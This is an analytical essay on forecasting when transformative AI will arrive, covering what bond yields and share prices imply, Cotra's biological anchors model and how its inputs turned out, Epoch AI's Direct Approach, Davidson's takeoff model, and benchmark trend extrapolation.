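The October medians may already be out of date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi describes many forecasters moving their dates sharply earlier in November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. He argues that much of the change came from people catching up with evidence they should have used months before. If he is right, their previous forecasts were biased late in a way that an outsider could have spotted. A matching move on Metaculus would add little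 support for the new dates, though, because its users may be relying on the same METR estimate.

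## Interest rates and share prices

Few traders will tie up money for decades in a contract about AI, but investors routinely buy thirty-year government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the yields on these bonds also contain a forecast of transformative AI, because people who expect an economic boom or the end of humanity have less reason to save, which pushes yields up. The market for US government bonds (Treasuries) is one of the most heavily traded in the world, so a few enthusiasts can't move it as they could a small betting market. But economists now disagree about whether good news for AI should raise yields.

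### Why expecting a boom raises interest rates

The argument is about the *real* interest rate, which is what a lender earns after inflation. Since an extra dollar matters less to people once they are richer, somebody who expects to be several times richer in twenty years would rather spend now, or even borrow. If most people think this way, more want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so interest rates rise until borrowing matches lending. People who expect humanity to die out also have no reason to save. Either belief should raise long-term real rates well before the event.

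Economists summarise this in the Ramsey rule:

$$r = \rho + \theta g$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the growth rate of consumption per person. Time preference, $\rho$, is how much less people value consumption for each year they have to wait, and $\theta$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If $\theta$ is 1, doubling somebody's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, and if $\theta$ is 2, it cuts the value to a quarter.

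Chow and colleagues include the risk of extinction in $\rho$. Written separately, with $\delta$ for the chance of extinction in each year, the rule is

$$r = \rho + \delta + \theta g$$

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1 and no extinction risk, growth of 1% gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use as their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more to protect themselves against bad outcomes. If $v$ is the variance of growth, the rule gains a term of $-\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 v$. News that the future might be either much richer or poorer could therefore lower the rate.

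Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with professional forecasts of growth over the next ten years. They measured real rates mainly with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices. An extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In a larger sample, where they subtracted forecast inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds, the difference was about 0.2 points. They trusted comparisons of changes over time more. Those estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged about 0.5, which is also an estimate of $\theta$.

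Real interest rates do seem to be linked to expected growth, but changes in expected growth explained only 1–10% of the variation in changes in real rates. The main analysis also excluded cases where expected growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, though most of the results held with those cases included. Using this link to predict the effect of a ten-point jump in growth is a very large extrapolation. Chow and colleagues planned a causal test using patent announcements, but it was still in progress in the November 2023 version of their paper.

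The evidence cited on the risk of death comes from studies of individuals. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. This supports the idea that people save less when they expect to die sooner, although a threat to everyone could affect interest rates in ways that a threat to some people doesn't.

### What a thirty-year yield can reveal

Suppose $\theta$ is 1, growth is 2% a year, and everybody is certain that transformative AI will raise growth to 12% in ten years' time. Average growth over the next thirty years is then

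$$\frac{10 \times 2\% + 20 \times 12\%}{30} \approx 8.7\%$$

so the thirty-year real yield should be about 6.7 percentage points higher than it would be without AI.

If the boom has only a 10% chance of happening, we might expect a tenth of this effect, or 0.67 points. The true effect is less than half as large. By year thirty, the boom would have made people $e^{20 \times 0.10} = e^2 \approx 7.4$ times richer than they would otherwise have been, so the bond's payment would be worth only $1/7.4$ as much to them. In the other 90% of futures, the payment keeps its full value. Compared with a world where nobody expects a boom, the bond is worth

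$$0.9 + 0.1 \times e^{-2} \approx 0.914$$

times as much, which raises its yield by $-\ln(0.914)/30$, or 0.3 percentage points a year. A bigger boom would hardly change this. Even if it made the payment completely worthless, the bond would keep 90% of its value and the yield would rise by only 0.35 points. A 10% chance of extinction within the thirty years has the same effect.

The table shows the rise in the thirty-year real yield, in percentage points, for different probabilities and values of $\theta$.

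| Probability of the boom | $\theta = 0.5$ | $\theta = 1$ | $\theta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.8 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| 100% | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

If the model is right, low yields are good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of an early boom. But investors could still see a 10% chance of one, because that would move yields by only 0.3 points, and many ordinary events move them as much.

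A single yield is also consistent with both an unlikely early boom and a certain late one. With $\theta$ at 1, the thirty-year yield rises by about 0.3 points if investors see a 10% chance of a boom in ten years, or if they are certain of one in 29 years. Comparing bonds of different maturities helps, because a boom that starts in ten years doesn't affect the ten-year yield in this model and so should open a gap between the ten-year and thirty-year yields. But the gap gives a date for the economic boom, which could come long after the technology that causes it.

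### Where yields stand in late 2026

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in a forum post, when they described long-term real rates as low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the markets were badly wrong. Rates are no longer low. According to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German financial site aktiencheck, US real yields on 23 November 2026 were 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty. The ten-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Buyers at a ten-year auction on 19 November got 2.903%, the highest at such an auction since July 2002, according to a companion article, *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

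These yields are still far too low for investors to be certain of a boom in ten years. If they were, the thirty-year yield would be 9.7% with $\rho$ at 1% and $\theta$ at 1, and 4.3% even with no time preference and $\theta$ at 0.5. The gap between the ten-year and thirty-year yields would be at least 3.3 points, but it was 0.4.

Smaller probabilities are much harder to rule out. Let $\Delta$ be the actual thirty-year yield minus the yield that the Ramsey rule gives without a boom. Turning the earlier calculation round gives the probability of a boom that would explain the difference:

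$$p = \frac{1 - e^{-30\Delta}}{1 - e^{-2\theta}}$$

With $\rho$ at 1%, $\theta$ at 1 and ordinary growth of 2%, the yield without a boom is 3%. The actual yield of 3.19% then implies about a 6% probability of a boom. If $\theta$ is 0.5, the yield without a boom is only 2%, and the implied probability is 47%. If $\theta$ is 2, the yield without a boom is 5%, which is already above the actual yield. Lowering the rate of time preference, $\rho$, from 1% to zero, with $\theta$ at 1, raises the probability from 6% to 35%. Economists commonly use values of $\theta$ from 0.5 to 5, so the choice of parameters can affect the forecast more than investors' beliefs do. This makes the forecast less precise but does not favour early or late dates.

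Changes in yields avoid part of this problem, since $\rho$ and $\theta$ probably don't change much from year to year. The ten-year real yield rose by about one percentage point in the year to November 2026, which could mean that investors had become more confident of a boom. But there are several other explanations:

- **Inflation and central bank policy.** Asianet Newsable's *US 10-Year Treasury Yield Soars To 24-Year High* attributes high yields partly to persistent inflation and to energy prices driven up by war in the Middle East. Real yields already exclude expected inflation, and the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked yields at the November auction implied expected inflation of only 2.15% a year. But the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates in September, and according to *US-Anleihen*, high central bank rates keep real yields up. Investors may also demand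 extra compensation for the risk that inflation is higher than they expect when they hold ordinary bonds.
- **Government borrowing.** In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron cite an official projection that US government debt will rise from 100% of GDP to 172% by 2055. The government may have to offer higher yields to find enough lenders.
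- **Data centres.** The Straits Times' *US 30-year treasury yield rises to highest level since 2002* (2026) also mentions heavy corporate borrowing, and Asianet Newsable connects the growth in corporate debt to the AI surge. A company that borrows to build data centres competes with the government for savings, whatever bond investors think about transformative AI.

Anyone who reads a rise from these causes as a forecast will get a date that is too early. Investors may not think current yields reflect much of a boom. According to Asianet Newsable, Barclays thought the September sell-off did not yet reflect the risk of sustained productivity growth.

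### Why yields might miss an approaching boom

Most bond investors don't study AI closely, and even those who do may not act on what they believe. Suppose an investor is convinced the thirty-year real yield should be 5% instead of 3.2%. She can borrow a bond that makes a single payment at maturity, sell it, and buy it back after its price falls. If everyone else immediately agreed with her, the price would fall by about 42% and she would make a large profit. If they took fifteen years to agree, she would have to keep paying to borrow the bond, and her lender could demand more collateral whenever its price rose. Few fund managers would keep their jobs through fifteen years of losses. The bet also offers no protection against extinction, since nobody would be alive to collect the profit.

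Yields would then stay too low as transformative AI approached, so a forecast based on them would be biased late. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates.

The Ramsey rule can also fail when investors pay full attention. Chow and colleagues point out that if new goods keep appearing, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become. It may also stay valuable if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In both cases a boom would leave interest rates unchanged, though a risk of extinction would still raise them.

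Unequal gains are a more serious problem, because they can make interest rates fall as growth rises. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. Workers who fear for their wages may want more safe savings, and their demand for bonds pushes yields down.

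An earlier model by Maresca had the opposite result. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumed that each household's share of AI labour would depend on its wealth when the technology arrived. One-year interest rates rose to 10–16% before the arrival, compared with about 3% if households did not compete for wealth. Using different assumptions about who benefits, Maresca therefore found that transformative AI could push rates far up or far down.

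### How yields move around model releases

If investors care about transformative AI, news about it should move bond yields. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) looks for such moves around major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The paper's July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. On average, yields on long-term US government bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

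Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by whether the Metaculus median for a general AI system had moved earlier or later around each release. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and showed no significant change around the other 13. The Ramsey rule would imply the opposite if faster AI progress meant faster growth for everyone.

The main result is unlikely to be due to chance, but the strength of the evidence depends on the length of the window. The study compared the real release dates with random dates from the same years, and corrected for testing many bonds. In a window of 15 trading days either side, a movement as extreme as the one around all 30 releases would occur by chance about 4% of the time. With 30 days either side, the figure was 13%. For the 17 faster-progress releases alone, the figures were 0.7% and 4%. The fall remained after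 controlling for economic news, but dropping two or three releases sometimes made it statistically insignificant. More than half of the release dates were in 2025, so many of the windows overlap.

In a simple version of the standard model with $\theta$ at 2, the bond market's response to the average release implies that investors cut their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points. Over 30 releases this would add up to about 1.5 points, which is a strange response to improving technology. Investors could instead have become less worried about extinction, or less hopeful about abundance so great that money no longer matters. Either change would make bonds more attractive. But such a change can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary bonds also gained value relative to inflation-linked ones. Both would be worthless after extinction, so a change in that risk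 alone shouldn't affect their relative price.

Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations. Maresca's is that the people who buy safe bonds expect to lose out. Ricardo Caballero's is that AI makes wealthy households richer, and they save much of the gain. Kung, Lustig and Paron propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. In The Two Cents, they estimate that an extra tenth of a percentage point of productivity growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 points if markets fully accounted for it. However, Andrews and Farboodi found no clear movement in the price of insurance against a US government default, which should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

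The type of model may also matter. Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) compares models that anyone can download with models that the developer keeps private. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields rose around open releases and fell around closed ones. Who gets the profits could explain the difference, but the result also means that a study's findings can depend on which companies it includes.

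It is also unclear how long the falls last. If each release had permanently lowered yields by 0.1 points, the 30 releases would have lowered them by about three points in total. According to the asset manager State Street, the ten-year real yield was about 1.9% in April 2026, slightly higher than at the end of 2022. The falls must have either faded or been offset by other forces.

These studies support the idea that investors give some attention to AI, which weakens the argument from inattention. They also make it harder to use yields as a forecast. If unequal gains explain the falls, yields could remain low until an economic boom begins, and anyone applying the Ramsey rule would expect transformative AI too late. When good news about AI lowered yields, they would conclude that the boom had moved further away. This late bias is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from one market over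 three years, and in 2026 the other causes of rising yields were making the forecast earlier.

### Why share prices don't give a date

High share prices show that investors expect AI companies to make large profits, but not when those profits will arrive or whether they require transformative AI. Suppose a company will earn nothing for $N$ years, and then has a probability $p$ of earning a steady annual profit $\Pi$ forever. If investors discount future profits at a rate $k$, the company is worth

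$$V = \frac{p\,\Pi}{k(1+k)^N}$$

If a company is worth $1 trillion and the discount rate is 8%, investors could be expecting a 50% chance of annual profits of about $235 billion after a five-year wait, or about $508 billion after fifteen years. A higher chance of success would justify the same price with lower profits. Investors' expectations therefore can't be worked out from the share price alone. A company could also earn $235 billion a year from useful software without changing the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

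Chow and colleagues give several reasons why even investors who are sure that transformative AI is coming might not pay more for these shares. If AI causes extinction, the shares will be worthless. If it goes well, governments may take over the companies or their profits, or the companies may have promised to give away much of the money. The company that succeeds might also be privately owned, so a stock index would not include it.

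Rising interest rates create another problem. Higher rates make future profits worth less today, which can cancel out the benefit of faster growth. If a company's profits grow at the same rate $g$ as the economy, and we ignore risk, the price of its shares divided by its current profit is

$$\frac{1}{r-g} = \frac{1}{\rho + (\theta - 1)g}$$

If $\theta$ is 1, faster growth leaves this ratio unchanged. If $\theta$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 1%, a permanent rise in growth from 2% to 12% cuts the ratio from about 33 to 8. The ratio rises only if $\theta$ is below 1. One sentence in Chow and colleagues' paper reverses this condition, though their numerical example is consistent with it. AI companies could still gain if their profits grew much faster than the economy, but their share prices would then depend on both the size of the boom and their share of the benefits.

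Data from several countries also suggest that investors should be careful with this signal. Gormsen and Lazarus (2025), in *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations*, separated changes in real rates by cause and found that those caused by changes in expected growth had little or even a negative effect on share valuations. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent movement around the 30 model releases in either the S&P 500 index of large American companies or the shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI.

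Ordinary commercial success would be enough to justify high share prices, so they are compatible with transformative AI arriving soon, late or never. Forecasters who treat high prices as a sign that transformative AI is near will tend to expect it too early. Low prices could lead forecasters to expect it too late if investors expected companies to lose the profits to competition or taxes.

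## Models that count the computing power required

Compute models start from the technology, whereas market prices reveal a forecast only through investors' beliefs. Several inputs to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, written for Open Philanthropy, have proved nearly right. But she assumed much slower progress in algorithms than researchers have since measured, and that alone could have made her median date of 2052 for transformative AI more than a decade too late.

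### The biological anchors model, step by step

Cotra asks when enough computation will be affordable to train a *transformative model*. Epoch AI describes this as a single AI model that would amount to transformative AI once many copies were running. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview about her forecasting model, Cotra sets the threshold for "transformative" at economic growth ten times faster than before.

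Cotra measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about $10^{23}$ FLOP to train. Nobody knows how many a transformative model would take, so she treats the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and makes six estimates, or anchors, of the FLOP needed to produce something similar.

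| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | $10^{32}$ | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
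| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | $10^{37}$ | 20% |
| Evolution | Every nervous system since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| None | All the anchors are far too low | – | 10% |

For the three horizon anchors, the training computation is roughly

$$C = F \times H \times n$$

Here $F$ is the computation the model performs per *subjective second*, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. The number of training examples, $n$, comes from measured relationships between a network's size and the data it needs. The *effective horizon length*, $H$, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. If a developer can judge each word separately, $H$ is about one subjective second, but if a month-long project has to finish first,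 $H$ is in the millions. Cotra considers $H$ the largest source of uncertainty in the forecasting model.

The other anchors also involve a lot of judgment. The raw figure for a human lifetime is about $10^{27}$ FLOP. Cotra raised it because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and because such a low figure would have implied that the largest AI systems of the time had a substantial chance of being transformative. For evolution, she assumed about $10^{21}$ creatures alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm.

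If we add up the weights from the cheapest anchor, the total passes 50% at the medium horizon, so the median requirement is around $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP. That figure assumes the algorithms of 2020. Cotra then projects three trends:

- better algorithms halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a limit that depends on the anchor;
- the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, levelling off after a millionfold fall;
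- spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.

Taking 2.5 years for the algorithms, *effective compute* (training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) grows each year by a factor of

$$2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2.5} \times 2^{1/2} \approx 2.5$$

which is about 0.4 orders of magnitude. Getting from $10^{23}$ to $3 \times 10^{34}$ takes 11.5 orders of magnitude, or 29 years at this rate, which gives 2049. The full model has faster growth before 2025, slower growth once the limits bind, and a wide range around each anchor, but its median is only three years later. Cotra rounded it to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

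### Which way the assumptions push

Affordable computation may not be enough. Developers might still lack an idea, suitable training data or the results of slow tests in the real world. They might also find a cheaper route to transformative AI that Cotra's model leaves out. If $A$ is the year when computation becomes affordable, $B$ is the year when everything else on the same route is ready, and $P$ is the year when some other route succeeds, then

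$$T = \min(\max(A, B),\, P)$$

The model estimates $A$. Ignoring $B$ can only make the forecast too early, and ignoring $P$ can only make it too late. Cotra expected ignoring $B$ to matter more in the near term and ignoring $P$ to matter more in the long term. In a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), she says the model probably overstates the chance of transformative AI by a date like 2025, because a few years is too little time to sort out datasets, testing and regulation. She says it probably understates the chance by 2075, because researchers would have had decades to find a different method.

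Underestimating spending or algorithmic progress makes $A$ too late. Errors in the brain estimates could go either way. A computer might need less computation than a brain, because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second and a chip can run long chains of steps that a brain can't. But a newborn brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, so counting only the computation a brain does after birth could make the estimated requirement far too low.

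### Cotra's revision in 2022

Two years later, Cotra moved her personal median from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In 2020 she had put the chance by 2036 at 15%.

The most important reason was that she had lowered her threshold for a transformative model. In 2020 she required a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. Part of the ten-year shift therefore comes from forecasting an easier milestone, and whether the transformation itself also comes sooner depends on how quickly the rest follows. The lower threshold also made short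 horizons more plausible, since programming offers quick feedback.

Another reason was that she corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar bought in 2020, which had been too low by a factor of nearly ten. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that error made the original date about two and a half years too late.

Cotra also described two opposing pressures on her own judgment. She had a motive to revise her forecast too little, because a large revision would make people doubt that her earlier view had been reasonable. But she also had reasons to favor an early date, since most of her friends already believed in early dates and one would make her choice of career look better.

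### How the inputs turned out

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the model's inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation. She left out the trend towards longer training runs, a small error that also made her forecast date later. The large error was in algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but Epoch AI measured 200%, a threefold gain. According to Alexander, she expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year overall, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale.

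Cotra warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers. The computation needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold by 2019, halving every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate, with a halving every two to three years, because researchers could optimise directly for a narrow benchmark but not yet for a transformative task.

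That adjustment explains only part of the error. A halving every 16 months is only a 1.7-fold gain a year, well short of threefold. According to Alexander, later research found that the measured speed of algorithmic progress can vary tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Matching a 2012 classifier was an easy task with few improvements left to find, while the most advanced systems still had many left.

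The measured inputs are better evidence of late bias than Alexander's further observation that a date in the 2050s now seems implausible, because that judgment rests largely on other people's forecasts, which may share a bias. If the anchors are roughly right, the error in the inputs shows that $A$ was too late. It doesn't test the anchors themselves, and it can't show when $B$ will be.

### Why the growth rate matters so much

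Let $R$ be the requirement and $C_0$ the starting level, both as powers of ten, and let $g$ be the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude per year. The computation becomes affordable after

$$t = \frac{R - C_0}{g}$$

years, and an error of $\Delta R$ in the requirement moves the date by $\Delta R / g$. The table keeps the requirement at $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, starts from GPT-3 in 2020, and changes only the growth rate.

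| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Date | Effect of a three-order error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold, Cotra's assumptions after 2025 | 0.4 | 2049 | 7.5 years |
| 5.6-fold, the same with threefold algorithmic progress | 0.75 | 2035 | 4 years |
| 10.7-fold, as in Alexander's comparison | 1.0 | 2031 | 3 years |
| 15-fold, from fivefold computation and threefold algorithmic progress | 1.2 | 2030 | 2.5 years |

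The model's growth rate turned out to matter more than its strange anchors, which drew much of the early criticism. Raising the rate from 0.4 to 1.2 orders of magnitude a year brings the date forward by about 19 years. At Cotra's original rate, the estimated computing requirement would have to be lowered by nearly eight orders of magnitude to have the same effect. Alexander notes that dropping every anchor except the medium horizon barely changes the result, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

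Fast growth in computing power reduces the effect of an error in the estimated requirement on the forecast date, but only while that growth lasts. Crox (2025), in *Takeoff Speeds Update*, expected physical computation to keep growing four- to fivefold a year only until about 2030, after which each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to keep up. If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2028 and by 0.4 after that, instead of continuing at 1.2, the forecast date moves from 2030 to late 2032. If the estimated requirement is also three orders of magnitude too low, the date becomes 2040, compared with 2032 under continued fast growth. A forecaster who corrected Cotra's growth rate but assumed that the corrected rate would last could therefore replace a late bias with an early one.

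A missing idea or a slow test delays transformative AI by years rather than adding orders of magnitude to the computation required. Suppose everything besides computation will be ready in 2038. With Cotra's original growth rate, this makes no difference, because the computation isn't affordable until 2049. With the faster growth rate, the computation is affordable in 2030, so the forecast is eight years too early. Assuming that computation is enough was fairly harmless when the forecast date was 2050, but it is much riskier now that the corrected date is close.

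The original model also left out the uncertainty in the growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, objected that Cotra used single values for the price trend and algorithmic progress instead of ranges. If growth rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 orders of magnitude a year are equally likely, the calculation gives 2077, 2049 and 2030 respectively. The median is unchanged, but the chance of a date around 2030 is one in three, compared with about 8% for that year in Cotra's model.

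### Whether the anchors locate the date at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could destroy humanity, thinks no correction to the inputs would fix the method. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) argues that the date depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the available computing power can be read off a graph. He thinks brains and AIs use computation so differently that comparing them is like using the brain's 20 watts to predict the power consumption of the first AGI.

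Yudkowsky's main historical example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs about $10^{13}$ operations a second and that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers reached that speed. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, only two years earlier than he forecast, but strong AI didn't follow. A later argument, which used the computation of all of evolution instead of one brain, gave $10^{43}$ operations. Yudkowsky says this was predictably too high, because researchers would find methods that needed less computation than repeating evolution.

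Yudkowsky believes that Cotra's date is too late, but his objection to the method is a reason for wider uncertainty, not for moving the date in either direction. Near the end of his essay, which is written as a dialogue, an imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy points out that if scaling up current methods could eventually produce AGI, Cotra's estimate is a rough upper limit on the date. If scaling might never work, the estimate isn't an upper limit, but there is also no reason to call it predictably too late. Yudkowsky concedes some of this. He says that the biological estimate reveals very little about the date, and that his own view of AI, which doesn't depend on the anchors, implies an earlier date.

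Karnofsky replies that the model is useful for bounding the date. By the time anyone can afford the brute-force route, somebody will probably have taken it or a cheaper one, so the estimate should tend to be too late. He calls this a soft upper bound because the brute-force route might not work. In terms of the earlier equation, $T$ can be later than $A$ but not later than $\max(A, B)$. Cotra also deliberately moved the estimate later, partly because such an extraordinary claim carries a burden of proof, and treated the result as a central estimate. The model's structure and this cautious adjustment therefore both make the published median later, while the bottlenecks it neglects make it too early. Without knowing the size of each effect, nobody could have worked out in 2020 whether the median was too early or too late overall.

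Karnofsky also disputes the lesson from Moravec. He himself expected transformative AI around 2060, and thought Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 looked impressive compared with the usual view at the time, that the subject could be ignored. Yudkowsky had added that forecasters always seem to put AGI about 30 years away, an observation he credits to Charles Platt, and that Cotra's 2050 fits this pattern suspiciously well. Karnofsky answers that the historical data follow the pattern only loosely, and that people who accepted Cotra's framework still reached median forecasts ranging from under 15 years away to 40.

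Yudkowsky suspected that GPT-3's exact architecture, scaled up to Cotra's brain-sized model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Alexander reports that scaling has since mostly continued to work and that no new paradigm has replaced it, which supports Karnofsky on this point. That makes the brute-force route more credible, but it doesn't show that this route would reach transformative AI at $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP.

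### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, avoids the brain entirely. It uses scaling laws, which describe how a language model's predictions improve as developers train it with more computation. Suppose a perfect judge reads a text one word at a time and tries to decide whether a person or a model wrote it. If each word gives the judge $d$ units of evidence on average, and the judge needs $E$ units to be confident, the model can pass for human over about

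$$k = \frac{E}{d}$$

words. More training reduces $d$, so $k$ rises. A model whose scientific papers no judge could tell from a scientist's should be able to replace the scientist in writing them, and the scaling law gives the computation needed to reach that length.

The computing power needed to train a model whose text passes for human is an upper bound on the requirement, because passing for human is harder than being useful. For example, a program can prove a theorem in a style that no mathematician would use. Developers may also find ways to train a capable system that use less computing power than making it imitate text. If the estimated requirement is too high, the forecast date will be too late.

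The bound is sensitive to the length of text. If $d$ falls with roughly the 0.15 power of computation, close to DeepMind's 2022 estimate for language models, then making $k$ ten times longer takes $10^{1/0.15}$, or nearly five million, times as much computation. If the forecaster sets $k$ to the length of a paper when the real job resembles a ten-year research programme, the supposed upper bound would be far too low. The scaling laws also come mostly from ordinary text, and may not hold for expert work, where there is much less data. Even a correct bound on computation gives a bound on the date only if computation grows at least as fast as the forecaster assumes and nothing else causes a delay. Any of these problems could outweigh the method's bias towards late dates.

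### When AI speeds up its own development

In Cotra's 2020 model, algorithms and hardware improve at rates that don't depend on AI's abilities. Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* models AI gradually taking over research tasks. Each newly automated task speeds up progress in algorithms and chips, and impressive systems attract more investment. Both lead to better AI and more automation.

According to Crox, Davidson's central estimates are that going from AI that can do 1% of tasks to AI that can do 20% takes two orders of magnitude more effective compute, and going from 20% to 100% takes another four. At Cotra's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, those last four would take ten years. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that Davidson expects them to take about three years, which implies average growth of about 1.3 orders of magnitude a year. Alexander also reports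 that adding this feedback moved the biological anchors median from 2053 to 2043.

Leaving out the feedback therefore biases forecasts late, but including it can overcorrect. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments, extra AI labour will speed them up less. Crox points out that new algorithms in Davidson's model reach new systems with no delay for training. The model also treats a task as automated once a firm could profitably hand it to AI after up to a year of adjustments, whether or not firms do so. If adoption is slow, the feedback will be weaker than modelled and the forecast too early. Kannegieter offers five arguments for later dates than Davidson's. One concern, which he develops in the comments on *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, is a shortage of high-quality data. AI-generated data would solve this only if both the individual examples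 and their overall distribution stayed faithful to the real world.

Crox updated the model in 2025 with two changes. The first replaced the expected growth in effective compute, about 2.5-fold a year, with the 12-fold growth implied by Epoch AI's measurements. This moved the date for full economic automation from around 2040 to late 2034. The second assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, which lowered the compute required for full automation from $10^{36}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP. Together the changes gave a date of late 2028. After allowing for slower growth in spending and trying other assumptions, Crox settled on a mean of 2030.

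Of the two changes, the growth rate is much better supported. It comes from data on real systems, though algorithmic progress is harder to measure than the number of chips. The 2.5% is Crox's own guess from a range of 1–10%, informed by tests on short research tasks and interviews with researchers. Crox acknowledges that the forecast would change substantially if current systems could do only 0.25%. In the model, full automation would then come later.

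## Trends in benchmarks and task length

Crox had to guess what the systems of late 2024 could do, whereas forecasters who extrapolate trends start from test results. These forecasters don't have to estimate how much computation a transformative system needs, but any errors in the tests also affect the dates they predict. A single test can make progress look too slow in one part of its range and too fast in another.

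### Scores near the floor and the ceiling

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and the score is the share that an AI system gets right. Since scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, steady improvement usually traces an S-shaped curve. A forecaster can roughly straighten the curve by converting each score $s$ to its log-odds:

$$L = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

On this scale, rising from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.71 and rising from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81, which Todd came to realise are nearly the same. Raw scores also understate progress near the ceiling, where going from 90% to 95% is about as large a gain as going from 50% to 68%. Forecasters who mistake these small increases in raw score for a slowdown will predict a date that is too late.

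A straight line through raw benchmark scores can predict progress too late. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% around the start of 2025 to about 41% at the end of that year. A straight line through those points reaches 94% in spring 2027, and a straight line through their log-odds reaches it in November 2026. According to Todd, AI had reached 94% by September 2026. If the scores are comparable, the raw-score line was about eight months late and the log-odds line about two.

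Faulty problems lower the score that a perfect system can get on a benchmark. If 6% of the answer keys are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 94%, so it would never reach a forecaster's threshold of 97%. The score alone doesn't show whether the missing points reflect weaknesses in the AI or mistakes in the test.

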